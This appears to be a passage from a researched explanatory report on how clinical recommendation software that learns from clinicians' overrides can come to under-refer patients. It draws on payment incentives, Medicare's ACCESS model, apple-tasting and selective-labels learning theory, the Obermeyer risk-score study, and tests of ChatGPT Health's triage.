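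An invented clinic shows how weighting can contribute. In one month its software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are for cardiology referral. Ten experienced clinicians, each with a weight of 2.8, receive 100 of the referral recommendations and reject 80. Ten less experienced clinicians, each with a weight of 1.4, receive the other 100 and reject 40. To keep the arithmetic simple, the software drops any type of recommendation with an acceptance rate below 35%, instead of fitting a reward model.

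| | Experienced | Less experienced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral recommendations | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Accepted | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Weight per response | 2.8 | 1.4 | |
| Weighted recommendations | 280 | 140 | 420 |
| Weighted acceptances | 56 | 84 | 140 |

The software stops recommending referral only because it counts experienced clinicians' responses double. With that weighting, the acceptance rate is 140 / 420 = 33.3%. Without it, the rate would be 80 / 200 = 40%, and the software would keep recommending referral.

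If the two groups' responses had been swapped, the same weights would have raised the acceptance rate from 40% to 46.7%. Weighting therefore moves the model toward whatever the more experienced clinicians favor, even when that means less referral. Singh and colleagues call the harmful case amplification bias. Highly capable clinicians may share a mistaken habit because they trained in the same region or work in the same organization, and the weights then move the model toward that habit faster than equal weights would.

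Once the system stops recommending referral, the clinic's override rate improves from 20% (200 rejections out of 1,000 recommendations) to 10% (80 out of the 800 that weren't for referral). But the 80 patients a month whose clinicians used to accept a referral recommendation now depend on those clinicians to think of referral unprompted.

From then on, the recorded acceptance rate for referral stays at 33.3%, because clinicians no longer receive referral recommendations to accept or reject. If the clinic ran a course on heart failure and its clinicians would then accept 70% of referral recommendations, the software would have no data reflecting the change.

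The capability estimates would also support the mistake. Suppose the software had started with equal weights. At an acceptance rate of 40%, its best guess would be that the clinician will reject any given referral recommendation. That guess is right for 80 of the experienced clinicians' 100 responses and 40 of the other clinicians' 100. The framework's rule would therefore rate the clinicians who reject more referrals as more capable.

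The model could still learn to recommend referral again, since the framework would record referrals that clinicians make unprompted. Singh and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that the model has no path to discovering its mistake. But clinicians who have learned to under-refer won't make such referrals often, and the framework would discount many of those they do make. When a clinician replaces one kind of care with another, the framework treats the change as a likely sign of a protocol or a lack of skill, and the reward model gives less weight to overrides attributed to a lack of skill. A junior clinician who rightly sends a patient to cardiology looks much like the nurse practitioner in the table of causes, who refers to avoid risk.

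Showing the referrals again wouldn't be enough either if the same clinicians kept rejecting them. The software can't recover because it lacks feedback, but its original mistake came from feedback it had. Correcting that mistake requires a judgment from outside the group, such as a guideline, as Singh and colleagues propose.

They also suggest that developers who don't build the full system should at least weight overrides by some indicator of skill and watch whether recommendations drift toward simpler actions. This would catch suppression bias, where referral replaces a treatment that clinicians find difficult, but it would probably miss under-referral, where recommendations drift toward treating complicated patients in primary care.

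### How payment affects referral

Singh and colleagues argue that payment strongly influences what software learns from clinicians. They consider referring the 67-year-old economically rational under fee-for-service, in which a payer pays for each visit or procedure, because the referral generates billable visits, the primary care clinician avoids perceived liability, and nobody loses money if treatment starts late. Software that learned from such clinicians would favor referral even when starting the drug in primary care was better for the patient.

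They conclude that learning what benefits patients in the long run requires contracts that reward outcomes. Yet their example of lost referrals is set in an organization with a value-based contract, a broad term for arrangements that tie payment to results or total costs. They say that many such contracts reward the wrong things, such as thorough coding of diagnoses.

The framework's scores could also directly reflect a financial motive. R depends on the contract as well as the patient, so the same referral can have a high value under one contract and a low one under another. A clinician could not tell from the screen whether a referral was missing because the patient didn't need it or because the contract made it expensive.

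Whether a fixed budget discourages referral depends on what the budget covers. If an organization pays for specialist care out of its own budget, each referral costs it money. If the budget covers only primary care, the practice has an incentive to refer more, because a referral moves work elsewhere at no cost to the practice.

Most of the research on this concerns capitation, in which a practice gets a fixed payment for each registered patient. *The Impact of COVID-19 on the Performance of Primary Health Care*, a case study from Poland, gives the textbook expectation, which is that capitation leads to too few services and fee-for-service to too many. Two studies of referral found the opposite of what that expectation would suggest:

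- In Ontario, *Association between primary care physicians’ practice models and referral rates to specialists* compared family doctors' referrals in 2019. Doctors in Family Health Teams, which combine capitation with team-based care, referred at higher rates than doctors in fee-for-service models and at about the same rate as capitated doctors without teams. The policy had aimed for fewer referrals.
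- In Ghana, *Effect of capitation payment method on health outcomes, healthcare utilization, and referrals* examined outpatients with malaria. With other factors held constant, capitation raised the probability that a patient was sent on for specialist or higher-level care by about 14 percentage points.

Both results make sense if the budget doesn't cover specialist care. In Ghana, the referrals counted were to services outside the capitation payment, and in Ontario, the provincial insurance plan pays specialists separately. Neither result shows how clinicians behave when their own organization pays for referrals, the situation closest to Singh and colleagues' example.

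Payment may not be the cause of the difference in referral rates in the Ontario comparison, because the province's practice models also differ in team structure and group size, as Liddy, Singh and colleagues noted in *What is the impact of primary care model type on specialist referral* (2014). A higher referral rate also doesn't mean that the right patients are getting referrals.

### Medicare's ACCESS model

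Singh and colleagues call ACCESS the clearest current example of the kind of payment they describe. It is a voluntary ten-year experiment in Medicare, the American public insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It began on July 5, 2026, and TechTarget reported that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had selected more than 150 organizations. The organizations manage patients' chronic conditions using technology such as remote monitoring.

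*CMS ACCESS Model Update* (Hethcoat, 2026) lists the annual payments per patient. An organization gets $420 in the first year for a patient with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or artery disease, and $360 for one at an earlier stage, for example with high blood pressure. It gets $180 for a patient with chronic muscle or joint pain and $180 for one with depression or anxiety. CMS holds back half of its own share until it has assessed results at the end of the year.

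The payment depends on the results of an organization's patients as a group, according to CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. Singh and colleagues instead describe it as a yes-or-no result for each patient. In the first year, an organization earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets. If 40% do, it earns 40/50, or 80%, of the full amount. The reduction can't exceed half. The threshold rises with each year of participation, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*.

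This weakens the incentive to find a small group who need a specialist. An organization with 1,000 patients, 600 of whom meet their targets, gets full payment. If 20 of the other 400 are doing badly because nobody referred them, finding them would not earn the organization anything extra. The targets may not reflect the problem anyway. For heart and metabolic conditions, they cover blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and blood sugar, and a patient with an untreated valve problem could meet all four.

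ACCESS can also penalize some referrals. CMS reduces payment if more than 10% of an organization's patients get certain "substitute" services for the same condition from another provider. The purpose is to avoid paying twice for the same care, and the effect on referral depends on the condition:

- For heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, the list consists of services such as blood pressure monitoring, diabetes education and nutrition therapy. It has no specialist visits, so referring a patient to a cardiologist doesn't count against the organization.
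- For muscle and joint pain, it includes evaluations by physical and occupational therapists.
- For depression and anxiety, it includes a first course of individual psychotherapy.

If 20% of an organization's patients with depression started psychotherapy elsewhere, the organization would lose 11% of its payment, or $20 of each $180. The maximum loss is 25%. CMS applies only the larger of this reduction and the one for missed targets, so referring patients doesn't lower the payment further if the organization's reduction for missed targets is already larger.

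ACCESS can't yet provide the heart failure data required for Singh and colleagues' example. Heart failure doesn't currently qualify a patient for ACCESS, and the heart and metabolic tracks exclude people with severe heart failure. A heart failure track is due in spring 2027 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

The program may eventually provide better evidence about payment and referral, because CMS randomly assigns patients to the program or a control group, initially at a ratio of nine to one. Evaluators will compare the two groups' use of services and outcomes. This could show whether patients in the program see specialists less often, but not whether any particular software was responsible.

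### Support for each step

The loop from clinicians' habits to missed patients has several steps, and the outside evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Payment leads clinicians to refer too few patients | Mixed. Referral varies with payment, but capitation went with more referral in Ontario and Ghana |
| Clinicians reject recommendations that are right | Good for drug alerts, where chart reviews judged many overrides inappropriate |
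| Software uses past responses to hide recommendations | Chen and colleagues put a learned filter for shingles vaccination alerts into use |
| Weighting by capability strengthens a shared mistake | Arithmetic shows that it can. Singh and colleagues report no measurements |
| A hidden recommendation gets no responses | True by definition, except when clinicians take the action unprompted |
| Nobody links later harm to the missing referral | Plausible, given how often heart failure goes unrecognized for months in ordinary care |

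The evidence for different steps comes from different settings. The drug alert studies don't involve software that retrains itself, and the vaccination filter had nothing to do with referral. Someone could test the weighting step fairly easily by fitting the model to a clinic's existing override records, with and without capability weights, and counting how many referral recommendations each version would show.

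Singh and colleagues warn that a system's failure to correct itself is hard to detect from inside that system. Finding few reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that the problem is rare.

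## What does learning theory say when feedback comes only from cases acted on?

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Such data have selective labels, meaning the true answer (the label) is available only for cases that someone acted on. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give other examples. Courts learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and hospitals get a final diagnosis only for the patients they test. For a clinical recommender, the action is recommending referral, and the label is whether the patient needed it.

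A bank can see when a loan it made goes bad, but not whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, warn that methods that ignore this gap in feedback can create feedback loops that "amplify and disguise historical bias".

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced the standard mathematical version of the problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992), which they developed into a journal article, *Apple Tasting* (2000). Apples arrive one at a time, and a learner decides whether to taste each one or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is throwing away a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In a clinic, tasting corresponds to recommending referral, and a good apple is a patient who needs it.

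Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also titled *Apple Tasting*, use an example that is easy to adapt to referral. Suppose patients come in many types and exactly one type needs referral, but nobody knows which. If the software received the correct answer after every patient, it could start by recommending referral for nobody. It would make one mistake, on the first patient who needed referral, and would then have the correct rule.

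With apple-tasting feedback, the software gets no information about whether a patient it didn't refer needed referral. If it fails to refer someone who did, its data about that type of patient don't change, so it makes the same decision for the next one. Only the number of such patients limits how often it can repeat the error.

The reverse example, in which every type except one needs referral, is easy. The software can recommend referral for everyone, and a single unnecessary referral identifies the exception. One-sided feedback is therefore most harmful when few patients need the action, as is usual with referral. The software could avoid missing anyone by referring the first patient of every type, but this could lead to many unnecessary referrals. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the problem as a trade-off between accuracy now and information that improves later decisions.

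### Testing some predicted negatives

Helmbold and colleagues' solution, the STAP algorithm, is to taste a random selection of the apples that the learner predicts are bad. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, give the probability of tasting such an apple as √((m + 1) / t), where t is the number of apples the learner has already tasted and m is the number of mistakes it has made. The probability falls as the learner tastes more apples and rises as it makes more mistakes. After 100 tasted apples, it is 10% with no mistakes and 20% with three. After 10,000 tasted apples and three mistakes, it is 2%.

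A version with a constant testing rate is easier to analyze. Raman and colleagues begin with any learning method that would make at most M₊ false positives and M₋ false negatives if it got the right answer every time. Over T patients, the software follows all of the method's referral recommendations. When the method recommends no referral, the software recommends one anyway with probability p. Mistakes then have three sources:

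- The method itself proposes at most M₊ unnecessary referrals.
- Random testing adds at most pT unnecessary referrals on average.
- Each patient whom the method would miss has a probability p of being tested, so on average 1/p − 1 such patients go home before a test finds one. Each find corrects the method, and after M₋ of them it has no such errors left to make. The software therefore misses at most M₋(1/p − 1) patients on average.

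With invented values of 10,000 patients, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the limits are:

| Testing rate p | Unnecessary referrals from testing | Missed patients | Total, including the method's own 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 1% | 100 | 396 | 506 |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 406 |
| 4% | 400 | 96 | 506 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 36 | 1,046 |

The total is lowest when the clinic tests a fraction p = √(M₋ / T) of predicted negatives, here 2%. This choice gives the general limit of M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes that Helmbold and colleagues proved. The calculation weights an unnecessary referral and a missed patient equally. If a clinic considered a missed patient 25 times worse, the best fraction to test would be 10%.

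The choice of whom to test doesn't have to be random. For the example with one critical type, Raman and colleagues' method would count how many patients of each type the software has passed over, and test the type once the count reaches √T. With 10,000 patients, it would pass over 100 patients of a type and refer the next one. It could miss at most 100 patients who need referral, and at most 100 types could reach the count, so it would make no more than 201 mistakes in total. Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that methods without randomness can learn whenever random ones can, as long as one of the candidate rules is always right, though their limit on mistakes is somewhat higher.

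Rare cases may call for more testing than the basic formula provides. Brantley and colleagues used STAP to decide when software that labels words should get a label from a (simulated) human expert instead of using an automatic one. In one task, finding names in text, most words aren't names and the automatic label is usually right. They found they had to shift the odds toward consulting the expert. For a label that accounts for 90% of the words, their adjustment raises a 10% chance of consulting the expert to about 79%.

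### What the guarantees promise

A mistake bound limits the number of errors over T cases. Raman and colleagues proved that when one of the candidate rules is always right, the best method's worst-case average number of mistakes must stay constant, grow like √T, or grow in proportion to T. In the example with one critical type, it grows like √T. It is between 12.5 and 201 over 10,000 patients and between 125 and 2,001 over a million, so the upper limit per patient falls from 2% to 0.2%. Software that never tests has no such guarantee, because its error rate may never fall.

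In medicine, two patients with identical records may need different care, so no rule is always right. The theory therefore gives an upper limit on regret, which is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule among the candidates. Raman and colleagues' limit is 3√(L × T × ln T), where T is the number of patients and L is the Littlestone dimension, a measure of how varied the candidate rules are. When L is 1, the limit is about 910 extra mistakes over 10,000 patients and about 11,150 over a million.

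These guarantees hold for any mix and order of patients, even one chosen to make the software fail. But they assume that every recommended referral immediately reveals whether the patient needed it, and that the candidate rules are fixed in advance and not too varied. They also count all mistakes equally.

Software can have low regret and still seriously under-refer. If none of the candidate rules can separate breathless patients with heart failure from those with lung disease, the best rule may miss the whole heart failure group, and software that copies it has no regret. Limits on total errors are also loose. The invented cohort of 10,000 patients has 110 missed referrals and 10 unnecessary ones, and these 120 errors would satisfy the limit of 201.

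Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order of the cases. Their example is a company deciding which job applicants to interview, and a clinic working through its list of registered patients would be in a similar position. For some sets of rules, mistakes then grow only logarithmically, which is far slower than √T, but for the example with one critical type they still grow roughly like √T.

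### When predictions change the data

Apple-tasting theory assumes that the learner's decision doesn't change the outcome being predicted. Predictions about people often change what happens to them, and the model is then retrained on the altered data. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two clinical examples. A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission may prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A model that predicts death may lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

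Let J(φ, θ) be the average error of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. Retraining replaces the current model θₜ with whichever θ minimizes J(θₜ, θ). There are two things one might want from the result:

- A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. In symbols, θ = θ* minimizes J(θ*, θ).
- A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it would itself produce. In symbols, it minimizes J(θ, θ).

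Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable, though not necessarily optimal, model if changes to the model alter the data only weakly enough and the error function is suitably curved.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict the risk of death for patients with one particular profile. Clinicians withdraw treatment more often when the predicted risk is higher, so the death rate rises from 10% when the model predicts 0% to 90% when it predicts 100%. The death rate is 0.1 + 0.8θ, where θ is the predicted risk. If the model initially predicts 30%, then 34% of patients die, and retraining raises the prediction to 34%. The death rate then rises to 37.2%, and with repeated retraining the prediction and the death rate both converge to 50%.

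At 50% the prediction is exactly right, and further retraining changes nothing, but the average squared error is 0.25. A model that always predicted 0% or always predicted 100% would have an error of only 0.10, because 10% of patients would die in the first case and 90% in the second. Both models are optimal in the technical sense, so optimal doesn't mean good for patients either.

### Retraining toward the wrong extreme

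These definitions assume that developers eventually get a label for everyone. Valdrighi and colleagues combine performative prediction with selective labels and prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as bad as the worst in the set of possible models.

Their proof of Proposition 3.1 uses a small example, given here in terms of referral. Every patient needs a specialist. A measurement x equals 1 for 10% of patients and −1 for the rest. The model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum, here 5. A patient's score is θx, and the software recommends referral if the score is at least 0. The estimated probability of need is σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function.

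If developers had everyone's label, they would minimize the average log loss, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to what turns out to be true:

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

This expression increases with θ because its slope, σ(θ) − 0.1, is positive throughout the allowed range. The best choice is therefore θ = 0, and everyone gets a referral.

With any θ above 0, though, the software recommends referral only for patients with x = 1. Developers who use only those patients' labels minimize log(1 + e^(−θ)), which decreases as θ increases. One round of retraining therefore moves θ to its maximum, 5, and it stays there.

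| | θ = 0 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated need when x = 1 (10% of patients) | 50% | 99.3% |
| Estimated need when x = −1 (90% of patients) | 50% | 0.7% |
| Patients recommended for referral | All | 10% |
| Average log loss on patients with labels | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Average log loss on all patients | 0.69 | 4.5 |

At θ = 5, the model has converged, every referral it recommends is necessary, and its measured error is close to zero. But its sensitivity is only 10%. The patients' needs never changed in this example, so missing labels alone caused the failure.

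The example is deliberately extreme. Its model has only one parameter, so raising one group's score must lower the other's. Most real models are more flexible. The example proves how large the gap can be, but not how large it usually is.

### Assuming the worst about unseen cases

Valdrighi and colleagues address the problem by including rejected cases in the calculation. Accepted cases count as usual. For rejected cases, developers know the people's characteristics but not their labels, so the method sets a lower and an upper limit on each person's probability of a positive label. It then penalizes the model roughly as if the true probability were whichever limit makes its predictions look worse.

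In the tiny example, the method improves the estimate even if developers know nothing about the 90%, so that l = 0 and u = 1. Retraining moves θ to about 0.1 instead of 5, which raises the estimated need in the hidden group from 0.7% to 47%. This is just below the cut, so the software still misses every hidden patient who needs a specialist. But if outside information showed that at least one in nine hidden patients need a specialist, the method would choose θ = 0 and recommend referral for everyone.

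Valdrighi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the method can end up from the stable model that full labels would give. The limit is tighter when the software rejects fewer cases and when l and u are closer together. They don't prove that the method converges.

Assuming that similar people have similar probabilities of repaying narrows the limits. If accepted applicants with a certain profile repay 60% of the time, and the probability can change by at most 0.15 per unit of difference between applicants, then applicants one unit away repay between 45% and 75% of the time. Data on accepted applicants can't establish the 0.15, because very different patterns among rejected applicants can fit the same data. To set it, developers need expert knowledge, further assumptions about the pattern, or a sample of people accepted at random.

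Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation based on American credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, the model assessed 100,000 applicants and accepted those whose estimated chance of repayment was at least 50%. Its decisions then changed people's credit scores. The model also had a penalty for treating Black and white applicants differently.

- The worst-case method came very close to the performance of a model trained on everyone's labels, and closer to its parameters than any competing method did.
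- Training only on accepted applicants did worse. Adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds barely helped, so more data of the same kind didn't solve the problem.
- A doubly robust estimator, a standard statistical correction for missing labels, failed completely. It needs every applicant to have some chance of acceptance, and a fixed cutoff gives some applicants none.
- Raising or lowering the assumed rate of change by half made no visible difference to the final error. Estimating it from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants gave a figure almost twice the true one, but the error rose by only 0.001.

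In some versions of the simulation, a rival method that estimates the missing labels also matched the model with full labels. The setting was also fairly easy. By the end, the method bounded the rejected applicants' average chance of repayment between about 16% and 24%, so most rejections were correct. The experiment therefore didn't test the situation in the tiny example, where the model rejects a large group that it should accept.

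### How well referral fits the theory

Unlike rejected loan applicants, whom lenders lose sight of, some unreferred patients return with a diagnosis or an emergency admission, and clinicians refer others without a prompt from the system. Feedback about missed referrals is therefore often late and hard to interpret, but seldom completely absent.

The arithmetic of random testing gives a rough estimate of how much these returns could help. Suppose one confirmed case is enough to correct the software about a type of patient. If 10% of missed patients of that type return with a diagnosis that someone connects to the missing referral, the software misses nine of them on average before the first such case. At 1% it misses 99, and at zero there is no limit to how many it can miss. A high average rate across the clinic doesn't help a type of patient whose own rate is close to zero, for example because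 these patients tend to get their later care elsewhere.

Delay adds to the number. Hayhoe and colleagues found a median of 972 days from first symptom to diagnosis. With that delay, software retrained every month would update about 32 times before the label arrived, and a clinic that saw one such patient a month would see about 32 more before it learned the first patient's diagnosis.

In the meantime, developers may label these patients as not needing referral, whereas the theory leaves their labels missing. If developers did this for the hidden 90% in the tiny example, retraining would still move θ to 5. Measured accuracy would be 100%, and the data would no longer show that any labels were missing.

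Labels for referred patients can also be wrong. If developers define need as a later emergency admission, a referral that prevents the admission looks unnecessary. Retraining would then lower the scores of the patients whom referral helps. A specialist's judgment at the first visit is a better label for retraining, because it comes before treatment has changed the outcome.

Unprompted referrals by clinicians resemble the random tests in STAP, except that clinicians don't choose patients at random. They refer the patients they recognize as needing a specialist, so the software gets the least feedback about the patients everyone overlooks.

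The numerical limits therefore don't apply to a clinic, but the distinction between a stable model and a correct one does. It applies whenever retraining uses labels that are missing or wrong for some group, even if some feedback is available. The case for testing some predicted negatives also holds, as long as neither the model's score nor clinicians' habits can exclude a whole group from testing. Clinicians also have an advantage over the apple taster, who can learn about an apple only by eating it. They can review a chart or order a blood test without making a full referral.

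## Which systems have been found to miss patients who need more care?

Researchers have found that a risk score American health systems applied to millions of people missed patients who needed more care, as did consumer chatbots and simple symptom checkers. They have also found referral tools that seem to miss very few. Almost all of these studies tested systems that weren't learning from clinicians' responses at the time. They can show that software with good overall figures misses patients, but not that the feedback loop described by Singh and colleagues was the cause.

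### When cost stands in for need

Many American health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial score. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

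The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anemia.

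To estimate how many Black patients the cutoff at the 97th percentile excluded, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally sick. The Black share of those above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The sample held about 100,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient observed for one year), so about 3,000 were above the cutoff. The number of these belonging to Black patients would have risen from roughly 530 to 1,400.

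The score used insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Anyone who checked the predictions against costs would have found almost no bias.

But cost measures the care that people get, which can be less than they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Their costs were lower for surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The score was therefore too low for some patients with unmet needs.

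Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
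| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by less than five percentage points in how much cost or illness they capture, so a developer could defend any of them on overall performance. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. (It stays below the 46.5% of the simulation, which used patients' actual health. A model has to predict it.)

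Doctors corrected little of this, even though the hospital had asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score levels would have given 18.3%, which is not significantly different. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index combining cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they hoped to include such improvements in a later version. There seems to be no published account of whether the deployed score changed.

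The study found that the score selected healthier patients over sicker ones. It doesn't give a rate of missed referrals, because it measured illness by counting chronic conditions, which doesn't show whether the program would have helped a patient. It also doesn't test a learned feedback loop. The score was fixed, and the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect of the program on the health measures they used. The study does show that labels drawn from past care can make a model under-refer patients before any clinician has responded to it.

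### The ChatGPT Health test

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with cases written by clinicians in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

They began with 30 clinical scenarios. Each had one version with symptoms and history only, and another that added findings such as laboratory values, which made 60 vignettes. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether relatives had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. With 16 variants of each vignette, they collected 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two adjacent levels, and for the other half only one:

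| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time advising an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. It usually over-triaged the mildest cases, telling people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

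The emergency figure is based on four vignettes covering only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. In ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |

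In the asthma case, the chatbot's explanations included the buildup of carbon dioxide, an early sign that breathing is failing, but gave reasons to discount it, such as the patient still being able to speak in full sentences.

The 64 responses are weak evidence about emergencies in general, because 16 variants of one vignette are not 16 independent emergencies. The researchers also ran 128 responses on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of them. Pooling both sets would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. A different choice of emergencies could raise or lower it.

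Test results greatly improved overall accuracy but did not appear to reduce under-triage of emergencies. Across all the vignettes with a single correct level, they raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Among the emergencies, under-triage was 56.2% with test results and 46.9% without them, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, reassurance from relatives made the chatbot more likely to change its advice (13.3% of responses, versus 3.3% without reassurance). Most of the changes stayed within the acceptable range.

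The study also found that ChatGPT Health sometimes failed to refer patients to a crisis line. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis banner in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the patient's risk. Across a wider set of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four.

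Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product at one point in time, so their results contain no information about learning from users or clinicians.

### Does the answer format explain the misses?

The prompt in that test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. People don't usually consult a chatbot that way. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the format mattered.

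They ran the same 60 vignettes, in the basic variant only, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They kept the medical facts constant and changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. The emergency column below covers the same four vignettes as before:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
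| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% (8 of 48) |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varies by less than six points, while emergency under-triage varies threefold.

Free-text answers don't come with a letter choice, so two language models judged which level of urgency each answer matched. The 50% is the share of their labels that fell below "emergency department now". All of those labels were for the next level down, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the answers were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check.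 The scale has no level for same-day care, and the judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

Whether such advice is a miss depends on the patient. It would probably work for someone who owns a glucose meter and follows the instructions, but it might fail someone who reads "be seen today" and waits until the evening. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe and agreed with the less urgent level.

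That physician also disputed that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma vignette without test results, which accounted for all eight misses with the original format. If the physician is right, many of the original study's 33 misses were reasonable advice.

The replication shows that 51.6% is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, and that changing the format can greatly change the measured rate on identical cases. It doesn't show which format is best. In a smaller experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect. Three models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they answered freely.

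The study also doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the researchers couldn't test because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. On the basic variants of the four emergencies, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of four, a sample too small to compare with 8 of 48. The one it missed was the asthma vignette with test results, which the six other models sent to the emergency department in all 12 runs with the same prompt. ChatGPT Health under-triaged that vignette in 13 of 16 variants. The format alone can't easily explain this difference, though the added reassurance from relatives may account for some of the 13.

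An earlier version of the replication paper argued that format, rather than capability, drove the failures. The researchers have since narrowed the claim. Each format produces a new answer, so their design can't distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

Neither study let the model ask a question and use the reply, although 37% of the free-text answers contained a question. The researchers propose tests with scripted patient replies. Real use may also have changed since February. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI has announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for medical records. More users may therefore now supply the kind of test results that helped with mild cases but not with emergencies. Both the original study and the replication used fixed models, and neither tested a feedback loop.

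Other chatbot studies give lower rates. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found under-triage in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). That count used trials the researchers had labeled as emergencies in advance. Among trials that clinicians agreed were clear emergencies, under-triage occurred in 35 of 430, or 8.1%. The chatbots' explanations often acknowledged severe deterioration but recommended only urgent care because the patient had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. This resembles the asthma explanations, where the danger lay in the course of the illness and no single classic sign was present.

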